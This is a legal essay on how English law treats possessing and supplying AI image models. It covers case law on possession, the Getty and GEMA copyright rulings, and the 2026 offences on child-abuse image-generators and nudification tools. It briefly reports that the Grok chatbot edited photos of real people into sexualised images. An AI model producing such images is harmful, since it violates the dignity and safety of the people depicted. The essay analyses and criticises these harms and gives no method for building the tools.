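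Copying also weakens the preventive argument for punishing possession more than it weakens the argument for punishing supply. Seizing a vial of nerve agent leaves one fewer in the world, but seizing one of 50,000 copies of a model doesn't affect the other 49,999 owners, and the person arrested may be able to get another copy. Punishing one possessor therefore prevents little harm, apart from any deterrent effect on others. Stopping the first person to publish the file could prevent far more harm than any later arrest, because that person may supply all 50,000 owners. Someone who reposts a file that is already on dozens of websites adds much less. The preventive argument is therefore strongest against those who make or first release such a file, weaker against later distributors, and weakest against people who merely have a copy.

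## What counts as possessing or supplying an AI model

A law that treats suppliers more severely than possessors needs a way to tell them apart, which can be difficult with AI models. Lord Wilberforce, a judge in the drugs case described below, quoted an earlier judge's remark that English law had never worked out a "completely logical and exhaustive definition of possession". The courts have developed the rules case by case, and the most useful ones for AI models come from cases about drugs and indecent images.

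### Control and knowledge

To possess a thing, a person must control it and know that he has it. *Warner v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1968) concerned the knowledge requirement. Warner had collected two parcels from a café, and the police found them in his van. One held bottles of scent and the other held 20,000 amphetamine tablets. He said he had assumed that both held scent. The trial judge told the jury that controlling the parcel was enough for guilt, and that ignorance of its contents was only a reason for a lighter sentence.

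The House of Lords held, by three to two, that this direction was wrong. A person does not possess something he does not know exists, such as a packet that someone slips into his bag. A person who accepts a parcel normally possesses its contents, but he may escape liability if he was completely mistaken about what kind of thing it held and had no reasonable chance to look inside. A mistake about the thing's qualities does not help him. Lord Pearce thought that a man who mistakes his heroin tablets for aspirin still possesses heroin, but that scent and tablets might be different enough to count as different kinds of thing. Warner still lost his appeal, because no properly directed jury would have acquitted him on the evidence.

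The Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to digital files in *Cyprian Okoro (No 3) v R* (2018). Okoro had received illegal videos through WhatsApp and said he had not asked for them and had not watched some of them. The court held that the prosecution had to prove that he could access the files and knew he had received them, at least as a group, but not that he knew what they showed. The statutes gave him a defence if he proved that he had not seen an image and had no cause to suspect what it was. That defence would be redundant if the prosecution had to prove he knew the content. This reasoning would not apply to a tool offence with no such defence, and a court might then require the prosecution to prove more.

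Control was the issue in *R v Porter* (2006). The police recovered 3,575 still images and 40 films from Porter's computers, but he had already deleted many of them. For 2,700 of the stills, only traces of thumbnails survived, and recovering those took equipment from the US government. The trial judge told the jury that Porter still possessed a deleted file because it was on his hard disk. The Court of Appeal disagreed and quashed both possession convictions. Whether a person controls a deleted image depends on his skills and software, so a computer expert with a recovery program may possess a file that an ordinary user with an identical disk does not. Prosecutors could have avoided the problem by charging Porter with possessing the images during the period before he deleted them.

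Criminal liability normally requires an act, so American lawyers have had to explain how possession can be a crime. Section 2.01(4) of the *Model Penal Code*, a set of model laws that many states have drawn on, treats possession as an act if the person knowingly obtained or received the thing, or was aware of his control over it "for a sufficient period to have been able to terminate his possession". According to the official commentary on Hawaii's version, "thing" here means only the physical object. Whether the person knew its qualities is a separate question about the mental element.

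In the second situation, someone who discovers an unwanted file has time to delete it. But in English law, according to *Porter*, someone who requests an indecent photograph and knowingly receives it commits the offence even if he promptly gets rid of it.

### Weights, adapters and hosted access

A man who knowingly downloads a model's weights to his laptop possesses them, even if he never runs the model. It should not matter that his laptop is too slow to run it, because he can send the weights to a faster machine, and the court in *Porter* gave the ability to send an image to someone else as one example of control. If he has encrypted the file and really has lost the password, he probably no longer possesses it. Being able to download a deleted model again does not mean he still possesses it, since otherwise everyone with an internet connection would possess every public model.

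Someone who keeps the weights on a rented server has control of the model if he has the password and can run, copy or erase it, even though the hosting company has the disk. The drugs cases support this result, because Lord Pearce thought that an owner could possess drugs while somebody else physically held them for him. The hosting company may also have physical control, but it does not possess the model in the criminal sense if it does not know the file is there.

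Cached downloads are harder to classify. Some image programs download a model automatically the first time a user selects it and store it in a folder that many users never open. In a case summarised in *Okoro*, a man viewed indecent images without knowing that his computer was saving copies in a cache. The court held that he did not possess the copies unless he knew of the cache. The same should apply to a model that a program has saved without the user's knowledge. But users who know that a program keeps what it downloads have a weaker argument. In *R v Harrison* (2007), which concerned automatic pop-ups on legal pornographic websites, the jury had to consider whether the defendant knew that the pop-ups were likely to show illegal images.

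A user who downloads a bundle of 200 adapters knows that he has the bundle, so under *Okoro* he probably possesses every adapter in it, including those he has never looked at. *Warner* would not help him much. An ordinary adapter and one trained to make abuse images are both adapters, so a court could easily treat his mistake as one about quality, like mistaking heroin for aspirin.

A customer who uses a hosted model receives pictures or text but no copy of the weights. He cannot move, alter or delete the model, and the provider can end his access at any time. He therefore does not possess the model in any ordinary sense, though he may possess illegal images he makes with it. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* defines "thing" to include a service, but it is unclear from that definition how a subscriber could possess one. The provider is a much more natural defendant because it controls the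 weights.

Whether possessing an adapter without a base model is a crime depends on whether the offence covers components, as the American machine-gun law covers a switch without a pistol. An offence limited to complete systems that can make abuse images would not cover the adapter alone. A person who has only the base model does not possess the adapter, however quickly he could get it. If he has both, keeping them on separate disks should make no difference, because he can load them together whenever he likes.

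### Whether a model is an article and contains its training images

Many tool offences concern an "article", a word that suggests a physical object, but the Fraud Act and the Computer Misuse Act define it to include programs and data. Where a statute has no such definition, the most relevant English decision is a copyright case, *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025).

Getty, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, an image model trained partly on Getty's photographs. Getty claimed, among other things, that Stability had imported and distributed an "article" that was an "infringing copy" of those photographs. Stability argued that an article had to be tangible. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed, saying that the word takes its meaning from its context, as in "newspaper article" and "article of faith". The copyright statute covers storage "in any medium by electronic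 means", and courts normally interpret statutes in light of later technology. She concluded that an electronic copy in cloud storage could be an article.

Getty still lost this part of the case, because an infringing copy must at some point contain a copy. Training on Getty's pictures had changed the model's weights, but the judge found that the finished model had never stored any of the pictures. She contrasted the model with a memory chip in an earlier case, which had been an infringing copy for the short time it held copied data.

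The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She described the point as novel and potentially far-reaching for AI models and other software, in reasons quoted in Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

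A week after the *Getty* judgment, a German court reached a different result in a case over song lyrics that GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had brought against OpenAI. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports that the court treated the memorisation of lyrics in a language model as reproduction under copyright law. The law firm Hogan Lovells says the judges thought it irrelevant that the model stored the words as probability values and not as plain text. According to CMS, another law firm, it was enough that the model could produce recognisable lyrics when prompted. The judgment was not final, and Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* notes that OpenAI had announced an appeal. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court stretched the meaning of reproduction by applying it to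 incidental memorisation.

The two judgments conflict less than their results suggest. By the end of the *Getty* trial, the dispute was about a model that had learned from copies but never contained any, whereas the Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics. Models may differ in whether they memorise particular works, and a single model may memorise a famous song but not an obscure photograph.

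Neither judgment settles what a model is in criminal law. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith was interpreting "article" in the copyright statute, and a court might be more cautious about extending the word's meaning in an offence that carries a prison sentence. More importantly, a tool offence does not require the tool to contain a copy of anything. If somebody fine-tunes a model to make abuse images, the model can fall within the offence because of its purpose, even if its weights store none of the training images.

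The question of copies matters more for the separate offences of possessing illegal images. The extreme pornography offence in *Okoro* defines an image to include stored data "capable of conversion into an image". This covers ordinary picture files, which are stored as numbers until a program displays them. Read literally, the definition might also cover the weights of any model that can generate a prohibited picture, including one trained only on lawful photographs. Because that would be so broad, a court would probably require the data to represent a particular image. Having a model that had memorised an illegal photograph and reproduced it on request might then count as possessing that photograph, while having a model that could only generate new pictures would not.

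### Kinds of supply

Uploading weights to a public website is the clearest form of supply. In *Getty*, the court treated Stability as responsible for distributing the versions of Stable Diffusion it released through Hugging Face, although each user started his own download. In criminal law too, making an illegal image file available for others to download can amount to distributing it. If an offence includes offering to supply, as the section 3A offence does, the uploader may commit it before anyone downloads the file. Many peer-to-peer programs automatically send parts of a file to other users while it downloads, so a person who thinks he is only obtaining a model may also be supplying it.

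A website that hosts somebody else's upload also delivers copies to users, but its staff may never have looked at the file. Liability should therefore depend mainly on what the site's operator knows and how it responds to a warning, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has exemptions for hosts on roughly those lines. Someone who only links to a model on another person's website does not deliver a copy. The link looks like an offer to supply the model if he uploaded the file himself. Otherwise it is better described as help, which prosecutors could charge under the Serious Crime Act 2007 if they can prove the necessary intention or belief.

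Selling access to a hosted model lets the customer use it without receiving a copy. In *Getty*, the judge held that using Stability's DreamStudio service did not import the model into the UK, because the model stayed on servers abroad. A criminal offence of supplying an "article" might similarly fail to cover such access. When the House of Lords debated the *Crime and Policing Bill* in March 2026, one speaker welcomed an amendment adding services to the definition of "thing", since modern AI is often a cloud service rather than a program on a hard drive.

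A developer might instead publish a training recipe, with the code, settings and a description of the training data, but no weights. The recipe is not a model, and a reader still has to find the data and train the model. It resembles a template for a 3D-printed gun, though a gun template leaves less to do. A statute that covers only finished models would not apply to the recipe, but one that covers any data intended for a crime could. A recipe for making child abuse images may also fall under section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, which makes it an offence to possess a "paedophile manual". According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the 2026 Act extends that offence to cover AI-generated abuse imagery.

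### Proving what the accused knew

It is usually easier to prove that someone knew he had a file than that he knew what it did. Okoro had stored some of the videos in a password-protected vault on his phone. A user had to select a file and then press an import button to put it there, which made it harder to claim that the file had arrived by accident. Download histories, folders that the user created and copies on a backup drive can provide similar evidence that someone knew he had a model.

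Lord Pearce expected people to open a parcel at the first opportunity. That expectation suits AI models poorly, because a model's weights are unreadable numbers and the obvious test is to run it. Someone who suspects that an adapter makes abuse images could commit a crime by asking it for one. They can lawfully read the description, but if they still can't tell what the adapter does, their only safe choice may be to delete the file.

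A file name alone is weak evidence, since a distributor may give a criminal adapter a harmless name or use a shocking name as a joke. A description on the download page is better evidence if browser records show that the accused opened the page. Some adapters come with a list of words that activate them, which may reveal the intended subject.

Training data are the strongest evidence against the person who made the model. If the police find a folder of abuse images, a log showing that the training program used it and the resulting adapter, the maker can hardly claim not to have known what the model was trained on. The same folder proves much less about a stranger who later downloaded only the adapter. In *Getty*, the judge relied on Stability's internal messages and on Getty's watermark in generated pictures, which together showed what had gone into the training data and what staff knew about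 it. She also noted that Getty had sent a letter of claim. Such a warning makes it harder for a supplier who keeps distributing a model to plead ignorance.

Saved test outputs can help show that the accused knew what a model does, because whoever made or opened them has seen what it produces. Tests that a police expert runs after the arrest can prove what the model can do, but not that the accused knew about it. The expert should also test the base model without the adapter. If both versions produce the same prohibited images, the test does not show what the adapter added, let alone that its owner knew it was for abuse.

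## The UK offence on child sexual abuse image-generators

Abuse images made with AI were already illegal in England before Parliament legislated on the models that produce them. The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to make or distribute an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child, which is an image that looks like a photograph, however it was made. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers possession of drawings, cartoons and other images that do not look like photographs, but neither Act covered the models. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, offenders were altering off-the-shelf models to produce abuse images and selling them at significant profit, and the altered models were not illegal.

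A man caught in 2025 with an adapter for making abuse images, but no images, would therefore have committed no offence by keeping it. Prosecutors would have had more options against the seller, but they would have needed to prove what he intended or believed about his customers.

The best-known figures on the scale of the problem come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to get them removed. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The IWF also found 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, a rise of 26,385% on the previous year according to the factsheet. The percentage is so large because the 2024 total was only about 13.

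The comparison with 2025 also leaves out an earlier peak. According to the factsheet, the IWF assessed more than 15,000 AI images and videos in 2024 and 2025 combined. If the charity counted the same way throughout, it must have assessed about 7,000 still images in 2024, so the number of stills fell in 2025 before rising again.

These figures don't measure the number of models. One model can produce thousands of images, and the totals depend partly on where the charity's analysts look. The factsheet's only evidence about the tools is an anonymous web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse.

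### What counts as an image-generator

Section 72 of the 2026 Act inserts sections 46A, 46B and 46C into the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Under section 46A, it is an offence to make or adapt something "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of, CSA images". The section's term for a thing made or adapted for that use is a CSA image-generator, and it is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply one.

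The word "facilitating" widens the offence considerably. A person who has only an adapter can be guilty because it facilitates the creation of images, even though it creates nothing on its own. American machine-gun law needed a special rule to cover conversion parts in the same way. The word could also extend the offence beyond AI models. A "thing" includes "information in electronic form", so a document of instructions might qualify if its author wrote it to help people create abuse images.

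For this offence, a "thing" also includes a service. If a website charges customers to generate abuse images on its own computers, its operator supplies a CSA image-generator even though no customer receives a copy of the model. The Esteves case left open whether someone who runs a tool for customers is supplying it under the Computer Misuse Act, but the inclusion of services settles that question for this offence.

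CSA images include the pseudo-photographs covered by the 1978 Act and the drawn or animated images covered by the 2009 Act. The Scottish version of the offence, in section 74 of the 2026 Act, applies only to photographs and pseudo-photographs. A model adapted to draw abusive cartoons would therefore be a CSA image-generator in England or Northern Ireland but not in Scotland.

Unlike the Budapest Convention, section 46A does not require the criminal use to be the thing's primary purpose. A model adapted to produce both adult pornography and abuse images can therefore still be a CSA image-generator. But the thing must be made or adapted *for* the prohibited use. A model made to draw everyday objects and scenes does not become a CSA image-generator merely because a determined user could get an abuse image out of it.

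### What the prosecution must prove

The possession offence requires no intention to use the generator, unlike the offence of going equipped, which requires proof of a criminal purpose. The neighbour in the earlier example, who keeps an adapted program and never runs it, has committed the possession offence unless he can prove one of the defences. This is true whether he kept it out of sexual interest or curiosity, although a judge would probably consider his reason when sentencing him.

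As with other possession offences, the prosecution must prove that the accused knew he had the file. It probably does not have to prove that he knew what the file did, because section 46A contains a defence of ignorance very similar to the one in *Okoro*. A man who never finds out that one of his 200 adapters makes abuse images would therefore have to rely on that defence.

Section 46A is less clear about people who make or adapt a thing. It does not state what they must know or intend, and its defence of ignorance does not apply to making or adapting. Any requirement of knowledge or intent would therefore have to come from the words "for use".

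A client who plans to sell abuse images might hire a freelance programmer to build the web page through which customers will use the image service. The programmer thinks the service is for advertising agencies. If "for use" refers to the maker's own purpose, the programmer is innocent, because he did not build the page for abuse. If it refers to the purpose the page actually serves, he may be guilty, and his ignorance is no defence.

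The first reading is more convincing. English courts presume that a serious offence requires a guilty mind unless Parliament has clearly excluded it, and it would be odd to convict an ignorant programmer while acquitting an equally ignorant person who later sold the page. On that reading, the missing defence matters little, because the prosecution must prove the maker's purpose anyway.

### Defences that the accused must prove

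The statute provides five defences and requires the accused "to prove" each one. Each defence therefore imposes a reverse burden, although a court could reduce some of these to evidential burdens, as the House of Lords did in *Lambert*.

The defence of ignorance applies to possessing, supplying and offering to supply. The accused must prove that he did not know the thing was a CSA image-generator and had no cause to suspect it. A man who suspected nothing is therefore still guilty if he read the download page without thinking and its description would have made a sensible person suspicious.

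A separate defence, which applies only to possession, protects someone who received a generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. It covers a file that arrives in a group chat, but it may not help someone who discovers an abuse adapter in a bundle he chose to download. He can rely on ignorance only until he discovers it. After that, if a court decides that nobody "sent" it to him unrequested, he has no clear defence for even the few minutes he needs to delete it. A prosecution in those circumstances is unlikely, but a drafter could have removed the risk by allowing everyone a reasonable time to delete the file.

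The remaining defences, in section 46B, also apply to making and adapting. They protect people who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings; members of the intelligence agencies carrying out their functions; and people working for or assisting Ofcom, the communications regulator, on online safety. A parent who finds a generator on a teenager's computer and keeps it long enough to hand it over could use the crime-prevention defence, which is not limited to the police. This defence is also easier to satisfy than the matching one for making abuse images under the 1978 Act, where the accused must prove that making the image was necessary.

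The offence has no general defence of having a good reason. The law on indecent photographs of children lets a person accused of possessing them prove a "legitimate reason", which can cover some research. An academic with a legitimate reason to hold abuse images might therefore have no such defence for holding the model that made them. The academic could argue that the research was meant to prevent crime, but a study of how image models store information, or of how offenders trade the models, may be too remote from any particular crime for that argument to succeed.

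### Websites, companies and directors

Many people obtain image models from websites where other users upload them. Section 46B has three exemptions for internet services, and its broad definition of an internet service provider includes such websites as well as broadband companies. One exemption covers a provider that carries a user's data across a network without choosing or changing it. Another covers a provider that temporarily stores the data to make transmission more efficient. Its conditions include promptly removing the stored data after learning that the original has gone or that a court has ordered its removal.

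The exemption for hosting matters most for model-sharing websites. A site's operator can store a user's upload without committing the offence if it did not know at the time that the upload was or contained a CSA image-generator, and if it promptly removed the upload or disabled access once it knew. The exemption does not apply if the user was acting under the operator's authority or control. Section 46B does not require operators to search their collections, nor does it define "promptly".

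These rules protect websites more than the defence of ignorance protects individuals. Someone who reposts an adapter loses that defence if he had cause to suspect what it was, whereas a host loses its exemption only if it knows. If three users complain that an adapter makes abuse images and the website's staff don't investigate, the staff have cause to suspect but arguably don't know. English courts sometimes treat a person who deliberately avoids finding out the truth as knowing it, so a host that ignores complaints could still lose its exemption.

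The hosting exemption covers only "storing information". Some model-sharing websites also run models on their own computers, so that visitors can generate pictures in the browser with an adapter that another user uploaded. The exemption may not cover this service, because it involves more than storage. The website would then have to prove that it neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the adapter did.

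A company can commit the offence, and under section 46C its directors, managers and other senior officers can also be guilty if it did so with their "consent or connivance". A director who learns that a subsidiary is selling abuse adapters and lets it continue is liable. Carelessness is not enough, so a director who never read the compliance reports is not liable unless he avoided them in order not to know. Under German law, by contrast, only individuals can be guilty, as described earlier.

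### Penalties, territorial reach and commencement

The maximum sentence for making, possessing or supplying an image-generator is five years in prison. The maximum is also five years for possessing an indecent photograph of a child, but three for possessing a prohibited drawing, so a person who has a tool that makes only drawings faces a higher maximum than someone who has the drawings themselves.

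The maximum sentence for making or distributing an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph is ten years. The first person to publish a generator, who may supply thousands of offenders, therefore faces half the maximum sentence of someone who creates one image. If prosecutors can prove that he believed his customers would create such images, they can instead charge him with assisting crime under the Serious Crime Act 2007, for which the maximum would be ten years. Parliament could have followed the Fraud Act, which sets a maximum for making and supplying articles twice as high as for possessing them.

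Courts in England and Wales will also be able to try British nationals and companies for acts abroad that would be an offence under section 46A at home, so a British developer cannot avoid the law by adapting a model in Spain. Anyone sentenced to at least 12 months in prison for the offence must register with the police as a sex offender. Under the Act, the special defence for slavery victims whose exploiters forced them to commit crimes does not apply to this offence.

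The Act received Royal Assent in April 2026, but section 72 does not start until regulations are made under section 255. The Scottish Ministers decide when the Scottish version starts, and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice decides for Northern Ireland, so the same model could become illegal on three different dates. In August 2026 the official text still marked all three versions as not in force. By mid-October ministers had made at least three sets of regulations starting parts of the Act, so whether it is lawful to keep a generator on a particular day depends on whether any of them brings section 72 into force.

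The offence has not yet come into force, so nobody can be guilty of it. News reports in October already described adapting and distributing these models as illegal, which was accurate only about what Parliament had decided. Once in force, the offence will apply to people who already have a generator. Possession continues for as long as someone keeps the file, so a man who downloaded one in 2024 will commit the offence if he still has it on the day the law takes effect.

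### Permission to test models

Under the law on abuse images, companies that wanted to make their models safe could not test the safeguards without risking an offence. A tester has to send the model requests that it should refuse, which is illegal only if the safeguards fail. In that case, the tester has deliberately caused the model to make an abuse image, which is a crime under the 1978 Act, and the company may then possess the image too.

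Section 46A would have made testing harder still. A laboratory might want to study the altered models that offenders use, to learn how they differ from the originals or to train filters to recognise their output. Merely possessing those models will now be an offence. The crime-prevention defence might protect the laboratory, but the laboratory would find out only after somebody had been charged and a jury had considered the evidence, a risk few companies would ask their staff to accept.

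The 2026 Act contains a technology testing defence, which the government announced in November 2025. According to the factsheet, the Secretary of State can permit relevant organisations to possess CSA image-generators for an appropriate purpose, such as preventing crime by testing what the models can do. Ministers said the arrangements would be open to AI companies and child-protection organisations.

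A permission granted in advance is much more useful to a tester than a defence at trial. It also lets the government set conditions, such as who may do the work and what happens to any images. But it does not help independent researchers whom ministers have not approved. The planned defence for hacking research would similarly protect only researchers with a particular accreditation. Limiting protection to approved people is easier to justify here, because far fewer people need to handle abuse images than need to scan computer networks.

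The defence allows testing but does not require it, so a company can choose not to find out what its model can produce.

### Manuals and websites for offenders

Section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 had already made it an offence to possess a paedophile manual, meaning any item containing "advice or guidance about abusing children sexually". The original definition of abuse left out offences that involved only pseudo-photographs and did not include prohibited drawings, so a guide to creating abuse images with AI generally fell outside it. The IWF found two such guides on offenders' forums in 2023, and the 2026 Act extends section 69 to cover this kind of guide.

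The manual offence resembles section 46A in that the prosecution does not have to prove that the possessor meant to follow the advice. Unlike section 46A, it has a defence for people with a legitimate reason for having the item, and its maximum sentence is three years. The two offences may now overlap, because a digital guide to making abuse images contains advice about abuse and may also be "information in electronic form" made to facilitate creating such images. If a court accepts both descriptions, prosecutors could choose section 46A, which has the longer maximum sentence and no legitimate-reason defence. A researcher who studies such guides would then have a defence to the manual charge but perhaps not to a section 46A charge.

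Section 77 of the 2026 Act instead makes it an offence to carry out a "relevant internet activity" with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse. The factsheet's examples include maintaining an abuse website, writing code for it, and controlling or providing access to it. The government wanted to punish the people who run such sites more appropriately than the image offences allowed. The offence does not cover a web designer who does not know what a client's site is for, or a messaging company whose customers misuse its service without its knowledge.

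| | CSA image-generator | Paedophile manual | Online facilitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering | Possessing | Running, coding or giving access to an online service |
| What makes it criminal | What somebody made or adapted the thing for | What the item contains | The accused's intention |
| Must the prosecution prove an intention to help abuse? | Not from a possessor or supplier | No | Yes |
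| Defence of legitimate reason | None in general terms | Yes | Not needed, because the prosecution must prove the intention |

An operator of a website that generates abuse images for paying customers could commit both the generator offence and the facilitation offence. The generator offence would usually be easier to prove, since the prosecution could focus on what the service was built to do. The facilitation offence is useful when there is no specially adapted tool. If someone runs a forum on ordinary software where offenders exchange advice and links, the software is not a CSA image-generator, but running the forum with the intention of helping them is a crime.

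The contrast also shows that Parliament did not regard proof of intention as impractical online. It required that proof for conduct that is usually innocent, such as writing code or moderating a forum, but not where the object has hardly any innocent use. This distinction is defensible for a model adapted specifically for abuse, but would be difficult to extend to a general-purpose model on the same terms.

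### Whether developers should have to assess the risk

Section 46A applies after somebody has adapted a model. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords who campaigns for children's safety online, wanted the law to apply earlier. During the debates on the Bill, she proposed requiring technology providers to assess the risk that people could use their systems to create abuse images.

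The argument for such a duty is that the developer can intervene earlier than the police. Offenders usually start with a model that a company built for ordinary customers. Before release, the company can test the model, change it or decide to offer it only as a hosted service. Once the weights are public, the authorities have to pursue each person who adapts a copy. A duty to assess risk would also apply to a careless company that has no criminal purpose and so falls outside section 46A.

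The Government addresses in its factsheet whether the offence would punish developers for other people's misuse. It says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse. This fits the wording of section 46A for general-purpose models, but the section does not exempt developers as a class, so a developer who adapts a model for abuse is as guilty as anyone else who does so.

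The assurance does not fully answer Kidron's proposal, because a duty to assess risk need not make developers criminals. A regulator could enforce it with fines, as Ofcom does with the risk assessments required of social media companies under the Online Safety Act 2023. The duty also faces practical objections. An assessment prevents abuse only if the company acts on it, a British regulator would struggle to enforce the duty against an anonymous developer overseas, and no company can investigate the risk thoroughly without legal permission to test. The new testing defence removes the last objection, which strengthens the case for a duty.

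Kidron's proposal did not become part of the offence, and sections 46A to 46C impose no duty to assess risk. For AI chatbots, Parliament instead gave ministers a power to make regulations amending the Online Safety Act 2023 to deal with illegal AI-generated content. That Act mainly regulates search engines and services on which users share material with one another, so a chatbot that produces an image for a single user can fall outside it. Ministers could close that gap with regulations, but until they do, the power places no obligation on any company.

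Campaigners consider this inadequate. In October 2026 the IWF used its new figures to urge the European Union to act as well. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), a news report, describes how the charity again called for binding laws requiring companies to build systems that cannot produce abuse images. Hannah Swirsky, the charity's head of policy, said companies must build tools "which cannot be abused this way". This rule would be much stricter than Kidron's. A company could meet a duty to assess risk by testing carefully and reducing the dangers it found, but a duty to make abuse impossible might stop it from releasing any capable image model whose weights other people can alter.

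## Bans on nudification tools in the UK and the EU

A nudification tool makes a fake intimate image of a real person, often from a photograph of them clothed. If the person is an adult, the image may be harmless because they consented to it. A law against these tools therefore has to address consent, which is irrelevant to abuse images of children. It also has to address general-purpose models that will undress someone in a photograph if a user asks.

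### Grok and the government's response

Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X found that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real people into sexualised images. Grok also answers questions and writes text, so a ban limited to dedicated nudification apps would not have covered it. In mid-January X said it had blocked such edits, which it could do because Grok is a hosted model.

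Parliament had already passed laws making it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to create one, but ministers had not brought them into force. According to *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), an article by the law firm Wiggin, the Grok controversy prompted ministers to act. But punishing users does not necessarily change what a provider offers them. *Grok around and find out. Or not* (2026), an article from the barristers' chambers 3PB, questioned whether enforcement against X would have much effect on such a large and influential company.

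The UK banned nudification tools themselves through the Crime and Policing Bill. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) described the government's new clause in February. The clause became section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which added sections 66I to 66L to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 and came into force on 29 June 2026.

### What section 66I prohibits

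Section 66I makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". As in section 46A, a "thing" can be a service and need only facilitate the creation of images, so the operator of a website that digitally undresses people in photographs on its own servers is supplying a generator.

The definition of the images comes from the offence of creating them. As quoted by the law firm Mills & Reeve, it covers an image that appears to be a photograph or film of a person, to be of an adult and to show that person in an intimate state. It excludes cartoons and, on its natural reading, a nude picture of a woman who does not exist, because that is not an image of any particular person.

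A tool's purpose is whatever a reasonable person would take it to be in all the circumstances. Suppose a developer sells an app as a design aid for fashion students, but its adverts show a clothed woman beside a blurred nude version of her. Even if he sincerely had students in mind, a jury can convict him if a reasonable person would conclude that he was supplying the app for making fake nudes. The German rule on hacking programs is narrower, because the developer must actually have had the criminal purpose.

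The definition of a generator does not depend on consent. If an adult performer paid a company to build a model that produces nude pictures only of her, the model would still be a generator. The company would need the defence in section 66I(4), which requires the accused to prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the generator being used without the depicted person's consent. This should be easy to prove if the company keeps the model on its own servers and lets only the performer use it. The defence is much weaker for an app that accepts any photograph and asks the user to tick a box confirming consent, since a user who intends to deceive will tick it anyway.

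The maximum sentence is three years. A court in England and Wales can also try British nationals and companies for things they do abroad. Sections 66J to 66L repeat much of the scheme for CSA image-generators, including the defences for preventing crime and for Ofcom's work, the exemptions for internet providers and the liability of directors.

### Comparison with the offence on child abuse image-generators

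| | CSA image-generators (section 46A) | Nudification tools (section 66I) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited conduct | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying, offering to supply | The same, except possessing |
| Images concerned | Realistic and drawn abuse images of children | Realistic fake images that appear to show an adult |
| Test of purpose | "For use", with no stated viewpoint | What a reasonable person would consider |
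| Consent of the person depicted | Irrelevant | Relevant only to the defence of reasonable steps |
| Defence of ignorance | For possessing, supplying and offering | None |
| Defence of taking all reasonable steps | None | Yes |
| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years |
| Commencement | Not in force in August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 |

Leaving out possession protects many people who would otherwise need a defence. A journalist who downloads a nudification app to write about it commits no offence by having it, nor does a parent who finds one on a teenager's phone. The drawback is that the police cannot charge a man merely for having the app on his computer. They need evidence that he made an image without consent, asked someone to make one, or made or supplied the tool.

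The gap is smaller for people who build their own tools. A man who trains an adapter on his former girlfriend's holiday photographs, so that he can generate nude pictures of her, has made a generator even if he never shares it. Bailie (2026) explains in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, that he faces up to three years in prison for making the generator, whereas only a magistrates' court can try the offence of creating the image. The reverse is true for abuse images of children, where making the image carries twice the maximum sentence for making the generator. A heavier sentence for the tool makes sense when someone supplies it to thousands of users, but less sense when a man builds one for himself.

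The missing defence of ignorance matters most to suppliers. Suppose a shopkeeper resells a bundle of photo apps without knowing that one of them removes clothes. If "all the circumstances" include what he had been told about the bundle, a reasonable person may conclude that he was not supplying it for that use, and the prosecution would fail. That would be better for him than section 46A, under which he would have to prove his ignorance. But a court might instead imagine a reasonable person who knows what the app does. The shopkeeper could then be convicted because of an honest mistake, unless he had taken all reasonable steps against misuse, which is unlikely if he did not know what the app did. The first reading fits better with the usual presumption that a serious offence requires a guilty mind.

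The nudification tool and CSA image-generator offences can apply to the same app. If a pupil uploads a photograph of a 14-year-old classmate, the result appears to show a child and so is not a purported intimate image. An operator who markets the app to schoolboys may therefore have made both kinds of tool.

The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police ten pages of guidance on all four sections. It was published on 15 October, three and a half months after the offence took effect. The guidance is non-statutory, so the courts can still interpret "reasonable person" and "reasonable steps" for themselves. It is unclear how much the police will use the offence. RUSI, a security think tank, argues in *Grok, Nudification and Addressing Online Harms to Women and Girls* that recorded crime figures do not reflect the scale of online abuse of women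 and that police methods have not kept pace with it.

### General image models with weak filters

As with section 46A, a general-purpose model is not covered merely because it can produce the prohibited images. A reasonable person would normally say that developers supply such models for illustration, design and photo editing. Weak filters alone do not make a photo editor a nudification tool.

The answer could change if a company launches a photo editor, learns within a week that most requests are for undressing women, and then advertises the feature or charges extra for it. A reasonable person might conclude that the company now supplies the editor partly for that purpose, and section 66I does not require the prohibited use to be the main one. A company supplies a hosted service anew to each customer, so it could be innocent at launch and commit the offence later. The case is harder if the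 company neither promotes the feature nor fixes it. Its inaction is evidence about its purpose, but a court could reasonably decide that tolerating misuse is different from supplying a tool for it.

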